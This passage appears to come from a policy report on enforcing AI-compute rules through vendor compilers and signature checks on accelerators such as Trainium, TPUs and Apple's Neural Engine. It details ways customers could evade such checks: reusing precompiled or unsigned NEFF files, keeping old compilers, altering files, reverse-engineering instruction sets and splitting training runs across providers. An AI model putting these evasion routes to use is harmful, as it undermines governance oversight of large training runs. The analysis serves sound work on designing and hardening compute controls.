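New code normally has to go through Amazon's compiler once before it can run on Trainium. The compiled file then runs on any machine with the right chip and Amazon's runtime, even without the compiler. Amazon also publishes more than Google does about the file's structure and the chip's instructions, so a skilled customer could probably avoid a compiler check more easily on Trainium than on a TPU.

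### From HLO to NEFF

Amazon's compiler, neuronx-cc, turns a model's HLO file into a NEFF, the executable that the Neuron Runtime loads onto the chip. Developers can run the compiler by hand instead of having their framework call it. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, one command turns `bert-model.hlo` into `bert.neff` for first-generation Trainium.

The options on that command can show what the job is for. `--model-type transformer` turns on optimizations for the transformer, the design behind most language models, and `--distribution-strategy llm-training` is for training a large language model across many workers. A compiler check could log these options with very little overhead, which would help identify jobs from honest and careless users. A hostile user could leave the options out and would probably lose only some speed.

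Developers who use PyTorch are moving to a new route called TorchNeuron. It makes Trainium a standard PyTorch device, so developers often only have to add `.to('neuron')` to the line that creates the model. TorchNeuron runs on Trainium2 and Trainium3 and became an open-source public beta on October 20, 2026 (Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing TorchNeuron*). AWS will stop supporting the older route, PyTorch/XLA, for inference on those chips in the next release of its Neuron software, version 2.34 (AWS, 2026).

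TorchNeuron can run operations eagerly or capture a larger graph with a PyTorch feature called `torch.compile`. Graphs captured with `torch.compile` evidently still go through Amazon's graph compiler, because AWS lists faster compiling of `torch.compile` models among that compiler's latest improvements. As on TPUs, a check would reveal less about a workload run in eager mode. But AWS intends eager mode for research and debugging and `torch.compile` for production, so a company starting a very large training run would have a good reason to choose the mode that gives the compiler more information.

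### What "direct access" to the instruction set means

The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) is Amazon's language for writing Trainium kernels by hand. *Compile NEFF Executables from NKI Kernels* (2026), by the programmer Jifeng Wu, gives a compact example. The kernel multiplies two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, which would take one line in ordinary PyTorch. It first divides the matrices into tiles. For each tile of the result, it copies a piece of each input from the chip's main memory into a faster memory, multiplies the two pieces, and adds the product to a running total in a third memory. It repeats this until the tile is finished, then copies the tile back to main memory.

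Each of those steps is a Python function that corresponds to an instruction on the chip. AWS calls this "direct access to the Trainium ISA" (instruction set architecture). When it announced an improved NKI in December 2025, AWS (2025) said that developers can choose individual instructions, decide where data sits in memory and set the order in which the instructions run. A graph compiler normally makes all these decisions.

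NKI developers don't bypass Amazon's compiler. A developer can name an instruction by writing `nisa.nc_matmul`, but Amazon's software still has to encode it in binary and place it in a NEFF file. AWS's *NKI Samples* shows NKI code entering the compiler just before the back-end stage. Wu's kernel reached neuronx-cc inside an HLO file of about 19 kilobytes.

A compiler check on Trainium could therefore read handwritten kernels, but only late in the process, after a check on the graph would have finished. Amazon's compiler already tests these kernels in at least one way. On newer Trainium chips, two physical cores can work together as one logical core, and compiling fails if a kernel's setting for this doesn't match the compiler's. Working out whether a kernel belongs to a forbidden training run would be much harder. NKI kernels can also contain loops whose length depends on data that arrives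 during the run, so the compiler can't count the operations in those loops in advance.

### Which parts are open source

AWS's statements about the NKI compiler are inconsistent. On December 2, 2025, AWS announced the release of the compiler under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use and change the code. In a note in the same announcement, it said the source code was in private preview, so developers had to ask for access. On December 22, AWS (2025) still described it as a private beta. *AWS to Open Source SDK for Optimizing AI Processor Performance* reported that the open-source release of NKI would begin in the first quarter of 2026.

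AWS seemed to be keeping to this plan in early 2026. Its list of public code repositories included one for NKI and invited contributions to the NKI compiler. In April, AWS (2026) moved NKI out of beta and let developers see the source code for all of NKI's programming functions. By August, AWS's product page described the compiler as "fully open-sourced". But the October version of the list, *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*, had no repository for the NKI compiler and no longer included the earlier NKI entry.

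AWS may have withdrawn the code, or may now distribute it another way, for example inside the NKI package that developers install. The statement on the product page isn't enough to treat the compiler as open. Outsiders would need to be able to find the complete source and build a working compiler from it.

*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reported that Amazon planned to open-source its software in two phases. The first would cover the PyTorch backend, the NKI compiler, and libraries of kernels and communication code. The second would cover the graph compiler, neuronx-cc, and the JAX software. Amazon has completed much of the first phase, but there is no sign yet that it has published neuronx-cc.

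| Part | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TorchNeuron | Connects PyTorch to Trainium | Open source, in public beta |
| NKI Library | Supplies ready-made kernels | Open source |
| NKI functions | Let developers write kernels | Developers can see the source code |
| NKI compiler | Translates those kernels | AWS calls it open source, but its October list has no repository for it |
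| neuronx-cc | Turns graphs into NEFF files | No public source code |
| Neuron Runtime | Loads and runs NEFF files | AWS supplies a compiled library |
| Neuron driver | Connects the runtime to the chip | Open source, according to AWS |

TorchNeuron's release makes little difference to a compiler check, because TorchNeuron mostly prepares work for lower-level software. Open-sourcing neuronx-cc would matter more, because a customer could then delete the check, rebuild the compiler and use it to produce NEFF files. Customers can already keep a copy of neuronx-cc from before the check existed, but rebuilding it from source would be more convenient and would also give them later bug fixes and support for new chips.

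### Running a NEFF without a compiler

Wu's May 2026 post shows how to compile a program once and then run it without the compiler. Wu first set an option that makes the framework write out the kernel's HLO file without running anything on the chip, then compiled that file into a NEFF with a single neuronx-cc command. A small library called Spike loaded the NEFF onto a Trainium chip and ran it. Wu's program then checked that the answer matched PyTorch's to within about a thousandth.

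Wu recommends this method to developers who want to distribute a finished kernel without the whole compiler toolchain. Amazon's compiler, neuronx-cc, produced the file, but the machine that ran the kernel did not need the compiler. Spike, part of an experimental project called *NKIPy* that is outside the official Neuron software, still needs Amazon's runtime to load the file.

Amazon supports this way of working. AWS's *Developer Guide* includes a sample C program that loads a NEFF, and running it requires only the right chip, the runtime, the driver and the NEFF. The guide also explains where to find NEFF files that a developer's framework has already compiled. AWS's *nrtpy (Neuron Runtime Python)* describes a tool that does the same from Python. AWS's *nrtpy troubleshooting* even advises users to compile kernels in one software environment and run them in another, though only because two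 AWS packages currently conflict.

Users also share compiled files with one another. Blend360's *Llama Inference in AWS Neuron Devices* describes a public store of precompiled NEFF files on Hugging Face, which lets people run popular language models on Trainium without compiling them themselves.

These practices seriously weaken a check that works only at compile time. Suppose Amazon adds a check to version 2.34 that refuses to compile a certain training step without a license. A customer who compiled that step under version 2.33 still has the NEFF and can load it on as many matching chips as the job requires. The customer may not need the compiler again for months, and until then the check can neither refuse nor log the work.

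A customer without an old NEFF could make a new one with an old compiler. When AWS dropped some components from its ready-made machine images in 2026, it told customers who still needed them to use an earlier image. For a check to work, Amazon would have to withdraw those earlier images or stop them from running on its machines, and it would still have no control over copies that customers had saved.

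Old files become less useful over time. A NEFF contains one program, and a developer who changes the model's design usually has to compile again. A NEFF compiled for one generation of chip also won't load on another. The runtime returns an error, and the user has to recompile. A new generation would therefore be a good opportunity for Amazon to introduce a check, because no customer would have older files that worked on it.

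### The missing signature

To close this gap, the runtime would have to reject files that the checked compiler hadn't approved, which in practice means testing for a digital signature. Amazon's documentation shows no sign of such a test. AWS's *Work with NEFF Files* lists every field in the 1,024-byte header at the start of each file, including the file's name and size, the version of the compiler's format, the number of cores the file needs and a hash of its contents, but the list has no signature.

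The hash can reveal that a file was damaged during copying, but it doesn't show who made the file, because anyone who changes the contents can calculate a new hash and write it into the header. They would need the signer's secret key to forge a signature.

The runtime almost certainly doesn't check who compiled a NEFF. AWS says the runtime "validates" the file before using it but doesn't explain exactly how, so it could in principle check a signature stored outside the header. But the documented function for loading a NEFF takes only the file's contents, its length and the cores to place it on, so the caller supplies no separate certificate. Customers also run neuronx-cc on their own machines, where a signing key would be no safer than one in libtpu.

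Someone could also change a NEFF after compiling it. The file consists of a header followed by an ordinary archive, which Amazon supplies a tool to unpack. The archive contains binary files of instructions for the chip's different engines, along with readable text files that list the program's memory buffers and describe how data moves between them. Replacing part of an approved program with something both forbidden and useful would take considerable skill. But someone who managed it could repack the archive and calculate a new hash, and nothing in the documented format would reveal the change.

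The readable files would also help an inspector. They give the size of each buffer and the names of some of the mathematical functions the program uses, such as GELU, which is common in language models. When Wu loaded the matrix program, Spike reported two inputs of 2,048 by 2,048 32-bit numbers, or 16,777,216 bytes each. A check in the runtime could therefore roughly estimate a model's size without its graph, whichever compiler version produced the file. Working out what the instructions do with the data would be much harder.

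Someone who read all of the chip's instructions might still miss some of the workload. According to the *Developer Guide*, the compiler can turn operations the chip doesn't support into code for the host computer's CPU and include that code in the NEFF. The runtime loads and runs this code with the rest.

### Where a signature check would have to go

Adding a signature to the format should be easy, because the header ends with 468 bytes of padding and two common kinds of signature take 64 and 256 bytes. Amazon's engineers would then have to decide who creates the signature and which part of the system checks it.

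Amazon could make the runtime refuse unsigned NEFF files, much as it already refuses files for the wrong chip. Amazon has announced that a future version of the runtime will reject programs containing a certain kind of data-copying instruction, and has told the owners of those programs to recompile them. It is evidently willing to make customers replace old files for technical reasons. It could announce a signature requirement in the same way, and most customers would probably comply.

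A hostile customer could keep the old runtime. Amazon can make this inconvenient, because a new driver sometimes requires a new runtime, as version 2.29 did. But customers following AWS's instructions install both the driver and the runtime with administrator commands, and AWS describes the driver as open source. A hostile customer could therefore keep the old driver too, or alter the new one.

As on TPUs, the signature check would therefore have to run somewhere the customer can't change, and Amazon would have to do the compiling itself. It would also need a policy for files already compiled by customers, including those in the Hugging Face store. Amazon could sign them all automatically, which would approve programs that nobody had inspected, or make their owners submit the original graphs.

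### Anthropic's kernels

Anthropic, the customer for which a check on Trainium would matter most, is also unusually able to avoid one. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic's Project Rainier, a very large cluster, was driving most of the demand for Trainium2. They also reported that Anthropic used its own inference software and only custom NKI kernels. Chen and Patel (2026) reported in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that, by October 2026, Anthropic was using Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models to customers and to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

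Checking only graphs would reveal little about these programs, because the main calculations would be inside the kernels. Amazon would have to extend the check to analyze NKI code, including code that Anthropic's engineers had reorganized for speed. Their kernels could be hard to interpret even if the engineers weren't hiding anything.

Anthropic may also know enough to write Trainium code without Amazon's compiler. In March 2025, Tom Brown, its co-founder and chief compute officer, told Semafor that Amazon had agreed to open up its instruction set to Anthropic. Brown called this a key benefit of switching to Trainium2. On Nvidia's chips, Anthropic's engineers had to work out the instruction set themselves.

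It isn't clear from Brown's remarks how much Amazon disclosed. If Amazon explained only what each instruction does, Anthropic received roughly what NKI now offers every developer, perhaps in more detail. If Amazon also disclosed the binary encoding, Anthropic could write its own compiler and package the output as a NEFF, since the file format is public. There is no report that Anthropic has done this. It would take a lot of work, and Anthropic can already choose individual instructions through NKI, so it would have little reason to do it unless Amazon's compiler started refusing programs it wanted to run.

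Anthropic seems to have the necessary skill. Gadi Hutt, a director at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip division, recalled lending Anthropic a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend soon after the company was founded in 2021. Before the weekend was over, an Anthropic employee had found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down.

Amazon also had commercial reasons to give Anthropic the greater access to Trainium that it wanted. According to an internal Amazon document from April 2024, first reported by Business Insider and cited by Semafor, AWS's largest customers used Trainium only 0.5 percent as much as they used Nvidia's GPUs. A chipmaker in that position has to give important customers what they ask for, and a compiler check would have restricted Anthropic's access.

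Amazon is in a stronger position now. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports, based on public benchmark results, that Trainium3 gives better performance for its price than Nvidia's GB300. It also reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company will start selling Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027.

Those sales will make a check harder to enforce, as TPU sales have for Google. But Amazon could still add a signature check to Trainium3 before the chip reaches its first outside buyers.

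## Other AI chips, and how long a secret instruction set keeps rival compilers out

Google and Amazon both keep the last stage of their compilers closed, but Amazon publishes much more about its chips. Other chipmakers differ even more widely, from Tenstorrent, which publishes nearly everything a programmer could need, to Apple, which documents almost nothing about the Neural Engine, the accelerator in its phones and computers.

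| Chip | Main compiler | Is it open? | Low-level programming | Does the loader check signatures on programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Written by Cerebras | No | Documented, through a language called CSL | Unclear |
| Groq | Written by Groq | No, though some tools around it are | Little public documentation | Unclear |
| SambaNova | Written by SambaNova | No | Little public documentation | Unclear |
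| Intel Gaudi | Written by Intel | Graph compiler closed; kernel compiler open | Documented for the vector cores | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend | Written by Huawei | Partly | Documented, through Ascend C and other languages | Unclear |
| Tenstorrent | Written by Tenstorrent, with outside contributors | Yes | Documented, including the instruction set | No such check known for users' kernels |
| Apple Neural Engine | Written by Apple | No | Apple documents none; outsiders have described much of it | Yes, in the driver |

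The rows for Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova, Gaudi and Tenstorrent describe their software as it stood in 2025, and some details may have changed. A check marked "unclear" may still exist.

On Tenstorrent's chips, a compiler check would achieve little by itself. Users could delete it from the compiler's source code or use the published instruction set to write a different compiler.

Huawei's position is less clear, and it matters more because Ascend is China's main alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. In August 2025, Huawei announced that it would open CANN, the software that connects AI frameworks to Ascend chips. The next month, Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said Huawei would release the source code for most of CANN but would open only the interfaces for the compiler and the "virtual instruction set". A virtual instruction set is an intermediate language that the vendor's software still has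 to translate for the real chip. If Huawei has kept to that plan, outsiders can write programs for the compiler but can't rebuild it.

CANN has become easier to use. According to 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, companies and universities now help develop it through committees and interest groups. Developers can write Ascend kernels on a free online service, with an AI assistant that generates, debugs and tunes the code. Uko (2026), in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, reported that Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek had released libraries for computation and communication, along with Ascend support for a kernel language called TileLang. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend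 chips* (2026). None of this shows whether an Ascend chip would run the output of a compiler that Huawei didn't write.

Commercial pressure probably explains much of this openness. Huawei, Amazon and Tenstorrent all want developers to switch from Nvidia, and developers want to see how a chip works. A vendor that kept its instruction set secret to protect a compiler check could lose some of those developers.

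### Working out an undocumented chip

Keeping a chip's instruction set secret protects a compiler check only if nobody else can write a compiler for the chip. One weakness is that the vendor's compiler has to contain the instruction set in some form, and vendors such as Google give customers copies of the compiler.

Anthropic's experience with Nvidia shows how far a determined customer can get. Tom Brown told Semafor in 2025 that the company had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer Nvidia's GPUs, meaning that they studied the finished product to work out the instruction set. Anthropic wanted its models to train and run more efficiently. Nvidia tries to hide this information from competitors, and Brown called working around that "really annoying". So secrecy cost Anthropic time and salaries but didn't stop it. Only a handful of companies have the people to do such work, according to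 Semafor. Brown also didn't claim that Anthropic had written a whole compiler, and learning enough to speed up a few important kernels is a much smaller job. (Unofficial compilers for Nvidia's GPUs do exist.)

The public record on Apple's Neural Engine is more detailed. The engine is far too slow for the training runs that worry regulators. The one in an M1 chip can reach roughly 12 trillion operations a second, and at that rate 10^26 operations would take about 260,000 years. But Apple has hidden the engine unusually well. It publishes no instruction set or driver interface, and apps reach the engine through a framework called Core ML, which doesn't report which processor did the work.

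*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) describes the chip anyway, from its arithmetic units to the commands its firmware accepts. Bryngelson measured how the engine behaved on two generations of Mac and decompiled Apple's software, turning its machine code back into something a person can follow. The guide covers 28 versions of the engine that Apple's compiler can target. Predictions about other generations held up when Bryngelson tested them on a second chip, which suggests that outsiders don't have to start again with each new generation. Bryngelson used an AI tool to help write the guide but doesn't credit AI with the reverse engineering, so the guide offers little evidence on whether AI can do such work.

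A few enthusiasts got basic access to the engine within about a year of Apple first putting it in Macs in 2020, but a full description took more than five years. *ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) recounts that a project called tinygrad was running single operations on the engine by 2021. Developers from the Linux community later wrote an open driver. By 2026, a project called Orion was training a 110-million-parameter language model, using the engine for most of the work and the computer's ordinary processor for the rest.

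None of these projects replaced Apple's compiler. tinygrad extracted programs that Apple's compiler had already produced, and the Linux project converts such programs to work with its own driver. The 2026 projects use Apple's software to compile their programs. This may be because a new compiler would be very hard to write, or because Apple's compiles almost anything the engine can run, which leaves little reason to write another. A company would have much more reason to try if the vendor's compiler refused its programs and billions of dollars were at stake.

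### From an instruction set to a compiler

A rival that knows a chip's instructions still has to build a compiler that uses them well. *Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that software makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of developing a new chip. A rival's compiler doesn't need all of that software, but it needs a back end that fits the data into the chip's small memories and produces correct results every time.

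Researchers can now generate much of this automatically. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT, a tool that takes a formal description of what each instruction does and generates a back end that plugs into XLA. The back end first looks for combinations of instructions that give the same result as a piece of the model's graph. If a chip couldn't subtract, for instance, the back end could add a negative number instead. It then tries to find a place in the chip's memories for every array. If the arrays don't fit, it tries another combination.

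Jain and colleagues used ACT to produce back ends for six designs, including Trainium, Google's first TPU and several research chips. On Trainium, ACT's back end could translate 2.3 times as many of the test kernels as Amazon's neuronx-cc. It compiled a large kernel of 390 operations in about half a second.

This is strong evidence that publishing an instruction set makes a rival compiler much easier to build, but weaker evidence about secret instruction sets, because ACT needs a description of the instruction set. Even on Trainium, ACT targets the instructions as Amazon documents them in NKI, so Amazon's software probably still has to turn the result into binary code.

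### What AI-written kernels show

Writing fast kernels for a chip with good documentation is one part of the work that AI has made much easier. Autocomp, a system from UC Berkeley, is a well-documented example. Hong and colleagues found that when they simply asked a language model to optimize code for an unusual chip, its training data had included too little such code for it to write valid programs, and it had trouble choosing which improvement to try first. Autocomp therefore splits the job into two steps. In the first, a model picks one optimization from a menu, such as cutting the arrays into blocks of a different size, and writes a plan. In the second, a model rewrites the kernel to follow the plan. Autocomp then runs the new kernel, discards it if the answers are wrong, and keeps the fastest versions for the next round.

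Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*, used Autocomp on first-generation Trainium with two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5. In each of ten rounds, Autocomp kept the six best versions of a kernel, wrote six plans for each version and tried every plan twice, producing up to 72 new programs. It also hid most of the menu of optimizations at random each time so that the models wouldn't keep choosing the same one.

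On six kernels from Amazon's tutorials, the results ran on average 1.36 times as fast as Amazon's hand-optimized versions and 13.5 times as fast as the code that Amazon's compiler produced from ordinary PyTorch. On nine test cases based on kernels that Amazon's own experts had already tuned, the average speedup was 1.9 times. Much of that average comes from one kernel, a type of convolution, which became 17 times as fast because the original had been moving data to slow main memory unnecessarily. The average speedup for the other eight was about 1.4 times.

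These gains depended on Amazon's documentation and compiler. The researchers selected the relevant instructions for each kernel and gave the models Amazon's descriptions and examples of them. When a program failed, the models also received the error message from Amazon's compiler. Autocomp writes NKI, so every kernel still went through that compiler. Another system for Trainium, *AccelOpt* (2025), also relies on Amazon's public guide to NKI.

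Writing instructions directly, without a vendor's compiler, has proved harder. *Contour* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two research chips with public documentation. It used the method from *KernelCraft* (2026), in which an AI agent writes a kernel, runs it in a simulator and repairs its mistakes. The agent produced a correct kernel in only 17 of 38 cases. On one chip, it spent about four times as much output on repairs and understanding the hardware as on making correct kernels faster. Gao and colleagues then gave an agent a back end generated from a description of the chip. The agent chose settings such as block sizes, and the back end wrote the instructions. This worked in all 38 cases.

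A rival would therefore do better to build a back end first and then use AI to tune its output. But Gao and colleagues' method needs a description that other software can derive from the chip's design files, and for a commercial chip only the vendor and its partners have those files.

Someone trying to avoid a compiler check might need a back end that handles only one combination of model, chip, number format and batch size. In *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, the engineer who blogs as maderix accepts that AI-written kernels can be enough for one model on one kind of chip, but argues that they can't replace a general compiler. Five kinds of model, four chips, three number formats and four ranges of batch size already give 240 combinations, and someone has to test and maintain kernels for all of them. This is a good argument about ordinary customers. For a large training run, even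 a user who needed only one combination would also have to coordinate thousands of chips and put everything into a form that the loader accepts.

Newer models are much better programmers than the ones Autocomp used, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. More importantly, none of these experiments tested whether AI could work out a secret instruction set. They all started with documentation, and maderix reports that the documentation's quality made a threefold difference to the success rate in KernelCraft's tests. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, also found few well-designed studies in which language models wrote core parts of a compiler. Relying on secrecy for many years because of this missing evidence would still be unwise, since AI could also speed up the tedious work of comparing programs with their compiled versions.

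### What a signature check adds

Secrecy and signatures are different protections. Outsiders now know a great deal about the program format of Apple's Neural Engine, but on an ordinary Mac they still can't run a Neural Engine program that Apple's software hasn't signed.

When an app submits a graph, Apple's system software compiles it in a separate process that the app doesn't control, and signs the result. According to Bryngelson, the engine's driver then verifies the compiled program's signature, checks that the file on disk is trusted and that nobody has swapped its contents after loading it, and prevents one app from attaching to another app's program. ANEForge bypasses Core ML and uses features that Apple never offered to developers, but it still loads only programs that Apple's software has signed.

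This is close to the design for a compiler check, with an isolated compiler, a signature and a loader that enforces the signature, but Apple's version has no policy about the program's purpose. Bryngelson used ANEForge to train a small image classifier on the engine, and Apple's software compiled and signed the training program like any other. The classifier reached 71.2 percent accuracy, close to the 72.9 percent of a similar model in PyTorch. A rule against training would have to be in the compiler and apply before it signs the program.

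The signature's protection also depends on the software that checks it, which is Apple's driver. The engine's firmware relies on the driver and tests only whether the program is well formed. The Linux project uses its own driver, so Apple's check presumably doesn't apply there. In 2021, tinygrad got access on a Mac only after its developers altered part of the operating system's permission checks. Apple has since added another barrier on the M5, where programs run inside an isolated component that even the core of the operating system can reach only through a restricted channel.

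Secrecy can also weaken over time in a way that a signature check doesn't. The first person to uncover a secret instruction set does most of the work, and if that person publishes the results, everyone else can use them. To get past a signature check, someone who knows every instruction would still have to steal the vendor's signing key, find a flaw in the check, replace the software that performs it, or disguise the workload so that the compiler signs it.

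Keeping the TPU's instruction set secret could give Google time to add a signature check, but a determined large customer could probably build its own compiler eventually. Once the check was in place, Google could publish the instruction set without letting unsigned programs run. Publishing it would help inspectors confirm for themselves what a signed program does.

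## What a compiler can and cannot learn about a workload

A signature check could force every program through the vendor's compiler, but the compiler would still have to determine what each program does. At best, it receives the HLO graph of a complete training step. From that graph, it can usually estimate the model's size and recognize that the program trains the model, but it can't distinguish a one-minute test from a two-month training run.

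### What an HLO graph contains

Each line of an HLO graph contains an operation and the shape and number format of its result. *Automatic Full Compilation of Julia Programs and ML Models to Cloud TPUs* (2018) lists the kinds of operation, which include basic arithmetic, matrix multiplication and other linear algebra, and operations that let chips work together.

The operations that coordinate chips matter because thousands of chips may train one large model. These operations mark where chips exchange arrays, and the graph can also include instructions for dividing an array among chips. Even Toulme's small graph has settings that let XLA determine how to divide each of its three inputs.

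An inspector needs to know whether the array shapes in a graph describe the whole model or one chip's share. If eight chips each hold an eighth of an 8,192-by-8,192 weight array, the graph for one chip may contain only a 1,024-by-8,192 array. Graphs may also differ between machines in one job. Basile and colleagues explain that TorchTPU lets some machines run slightly different programs from the rest, for instance because one also keeps the logs.

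XLA estimates how long operations will take. According to OpenXLA's *LHS Cost Model*, its scheduler uses tables of measured performance for matrix multiplications and exchanges between chips, and formulas for most other operations. These estimates help XLA produce fast code, but they are a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. In Toulme's trace, the kernel with the first matrix multiplication performs more than 131,000 operations and has an estimated time of 2,248 clock cycles, while another kernel performs only 48 operations and has an estimated time of 2,120 cycles. A compiler check would have to count operations from the shapes of the arrays instead.

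### How to recognize training

A training step has three parts. The forward pass makes a prediction and calculates its error. The backward pass calculates gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. *Auto-Parallelizing Large Models with Rhino* (2023) explains that frameworks can write both passes as graphs of operations, which compilers such as XLA accept.

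Suppose a developer wanted to train the first layer of Toulme's program as part of a larger model. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies a 16-by-64 input, *x*, by a 64-by-64 weight array, *W*, which takes 131,072 operations. The backward pass begins with *G*, a 16-by-64 array of gradients from the next layer, and performs two multiplications:

- *x*, with its rows and columns swapped, times *G* gives the 64-by-64 gradient for the weights.
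- *G* times *W*, with its rows and columns swapped, gives the 16-by-64 gradient for the previous layer.

Each of these also takes 131,072 operations, so training the layer takes three times as much arithmetic as using it.

This pattern repeats throughout the model and is easy to find in an ordinary graph. The optimizer adds another sign of training. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, so the training graph for this layer would take in three 64-by-64 arrays (the weights and the two sets of averages) and return updated versions of all three. A program that only runs a finished model does not need to return new weights.

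Some weather and engineering programs calculate gradients without training an AI model, and some training methods have no backward pass. These training methods try many slightly different sets of weights and move toward the ones that work best. They are usually much less efficient for large models, but a rule that looked only for a backward pass would miss them.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph contains the shape of the training data, such as 2,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens, but normally not the data itself. Shapes may give clues about the kind of data. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens probably handles ordinary language, while one with a few dozen might handle DNA or proteins. But the shapes would not distinguish a language model trained on novels from one trained on computer viruses.

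The graph also doesn't include the developer's purpose. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The program that generates the attempts can be identical to the one that answers customers' questions. A compiler would classify both as inference, although the first is part of training.

The graph also doesn't show where the weights came from. They enter the program as input arrays, so the same training step could start from random numbers, continue an earlier run or modify a stolen model. Without labels, it may be unclear which inputs are weights. Toulme's graph labels them "w1" and "w2" only because the Python code used those variable names.

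Finally, the graph usually omits how many times the program will run. A developer can put several training steps in a loop inside one graph, but the Python code outside it normally decides when to stop. An honest developer's graph may contain a clue here too. For example, MaxText compiles the learning-rate schedule into the training step, and that schedule can include the planned number of steps. But the developer could easily change the plan later, or supply the learning rate as an input instead.

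### An example with a trillion parameters

Not knowing the number of repetitions matters most for rules based on total computation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked order. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so where the weights came from also matters.

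Consider a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token. It has *N* = 10^12 parameters and processes *T* = 1.6 × 10^7 tokens in each training step. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2*N* operations. The backward pass takes twice as many. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, give the resulting estimate of 6*N* operations for both passes. The totals are:

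- forward pass only: 2*NT* = 2 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^7 = 3.2 × 10^19 operations
- full training step: 6*NT* = 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^7 = 9.6 × 10^19 operations

Training reaches 10^26 operations after about 1.04 million steps and roughly 17 trillion tokens. Running the same step only ten times takes about 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The compiler receives the same graph and produces the same executable in both cases.

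The difference would be obvious from the data center's records. Suppose the developer has 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One step then takes 4.8 seconds, ten steps take 48 seconds, and the full run takes 58 days.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a cloud provider to estimate the total number of operations a customer has run. The provider can multiply the chips' maximum speed by the hours of use and an assumed efficiency, or it can take measurements from the hardware. If each chip in this example has a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 58 days. That is two and a half times the true figure, so an estimate made the first way depends heavily on the assumed efficiency.

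If the compiler found 9.6 × 10^19 operations in the training step, and the runtime recorded how often the step ran, the provider could multiply the two to get the total without guessing the efficiency. But the provider would need a run-time count of steps that the customer couldn't alter, and the compiler can't supply one.

Counting the operations in one step also takes care. A mixture-of-experts model with 10^12 parameters might use only 5 × 10^10 of them for each token, and applying the dense formula to its total size would then overstate the arithmetic twentyfold. Adding up the multiplications in the graph would be better. But developers often write a model's repeated layers as a loop, and counting the loop's contents only once would make a 128-layer model look like a one-layer model.

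Regulators would also have to decide whether to count repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the entire forward pass, each step takes about 8*NT* operations, and the chips reach 10^26 operations after about 780,000 steps instead of 1.04 million.

### Custom calls and fragments

A compiler's count of a workload's operations leaves out the work done inside a custom call. OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* describes a kind whose code the developer registers separately, when the program runs. If such a call takes in two large matrices and returns a third, the compiler can't tell from those inputs and outputs whether it multiplies them once or a thousand times.

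How much a graph-level estimate misses depends on what the developer puts in the custom calls. Many developers use them only for attention. In a dense trillion-parameter model with 128 layers, each 25,600 numbers wide, and sequences of 8,192 tokens, comparing every pair of tokens adds only about 5 percent to the 6*NT* estimate, so an estimate that left it out would still be close to the total. But if the developer writes the main matrix multiplications by hand, as Anthropic reportedly does on Trainium, a graph-level estimate could miss nearly all of the computation.

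On TPUs, Google could extend the count to Pallas kernels by analyzing LLO instead of HLO. Developers looking for slow code can already analyze LLO with the options in OpenXLA's *custom call profiling*. Developers can also attach their own estimate of a Pallas kernel's arithmetic, which is useful for scheduling, but a provider can't rely on it to catch misuse because the developer could lie. A cautious provider might send a program to a human reviewer if kernels it can't analyze handle most of the weights.

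The compiler gets less information about a workload when PyTorch sends operations one at a time and reuses those it has already compiled. Because a model mostly repeats the same layer, the compiler's log could look the same for a model with 12 layers as for one with 128. An inspector might still recognize pieces of a backward pass but couldn't add them up to find the model's size.

### Splitting a large job

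A developer can also split a training run among several accounts or cloud providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a bank transfer to stay under a reporting limit. The jobs can run one after another, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, or run at the same time and exchange updates.

Splitting a job among providers can leave the model's full size visible to each compiler. Suppose four providers each train the trillion-parameter model on a quarter of the tokens. Each compiler's count falls to 2.4 × 10^19 operations per step, but every graph still contains all 10^12 parameters. A rule requiring a license for large models would still apply to each part. A rule based on total computation would fail unless someone added the parts together. The vendor might be able to add them even across different clouds, because its compiler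 could have logged nearly identical graphs from several accounts.

Seferis and Fist propose finding such jobs from providers' records. Their method measures three things: the total operations available to a job, the operations available per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds the threshold for any of these counts as potential training. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the legal limit, so that smaller parts are still flagged. A second procedure then adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they run in sequence or exchange enough data.

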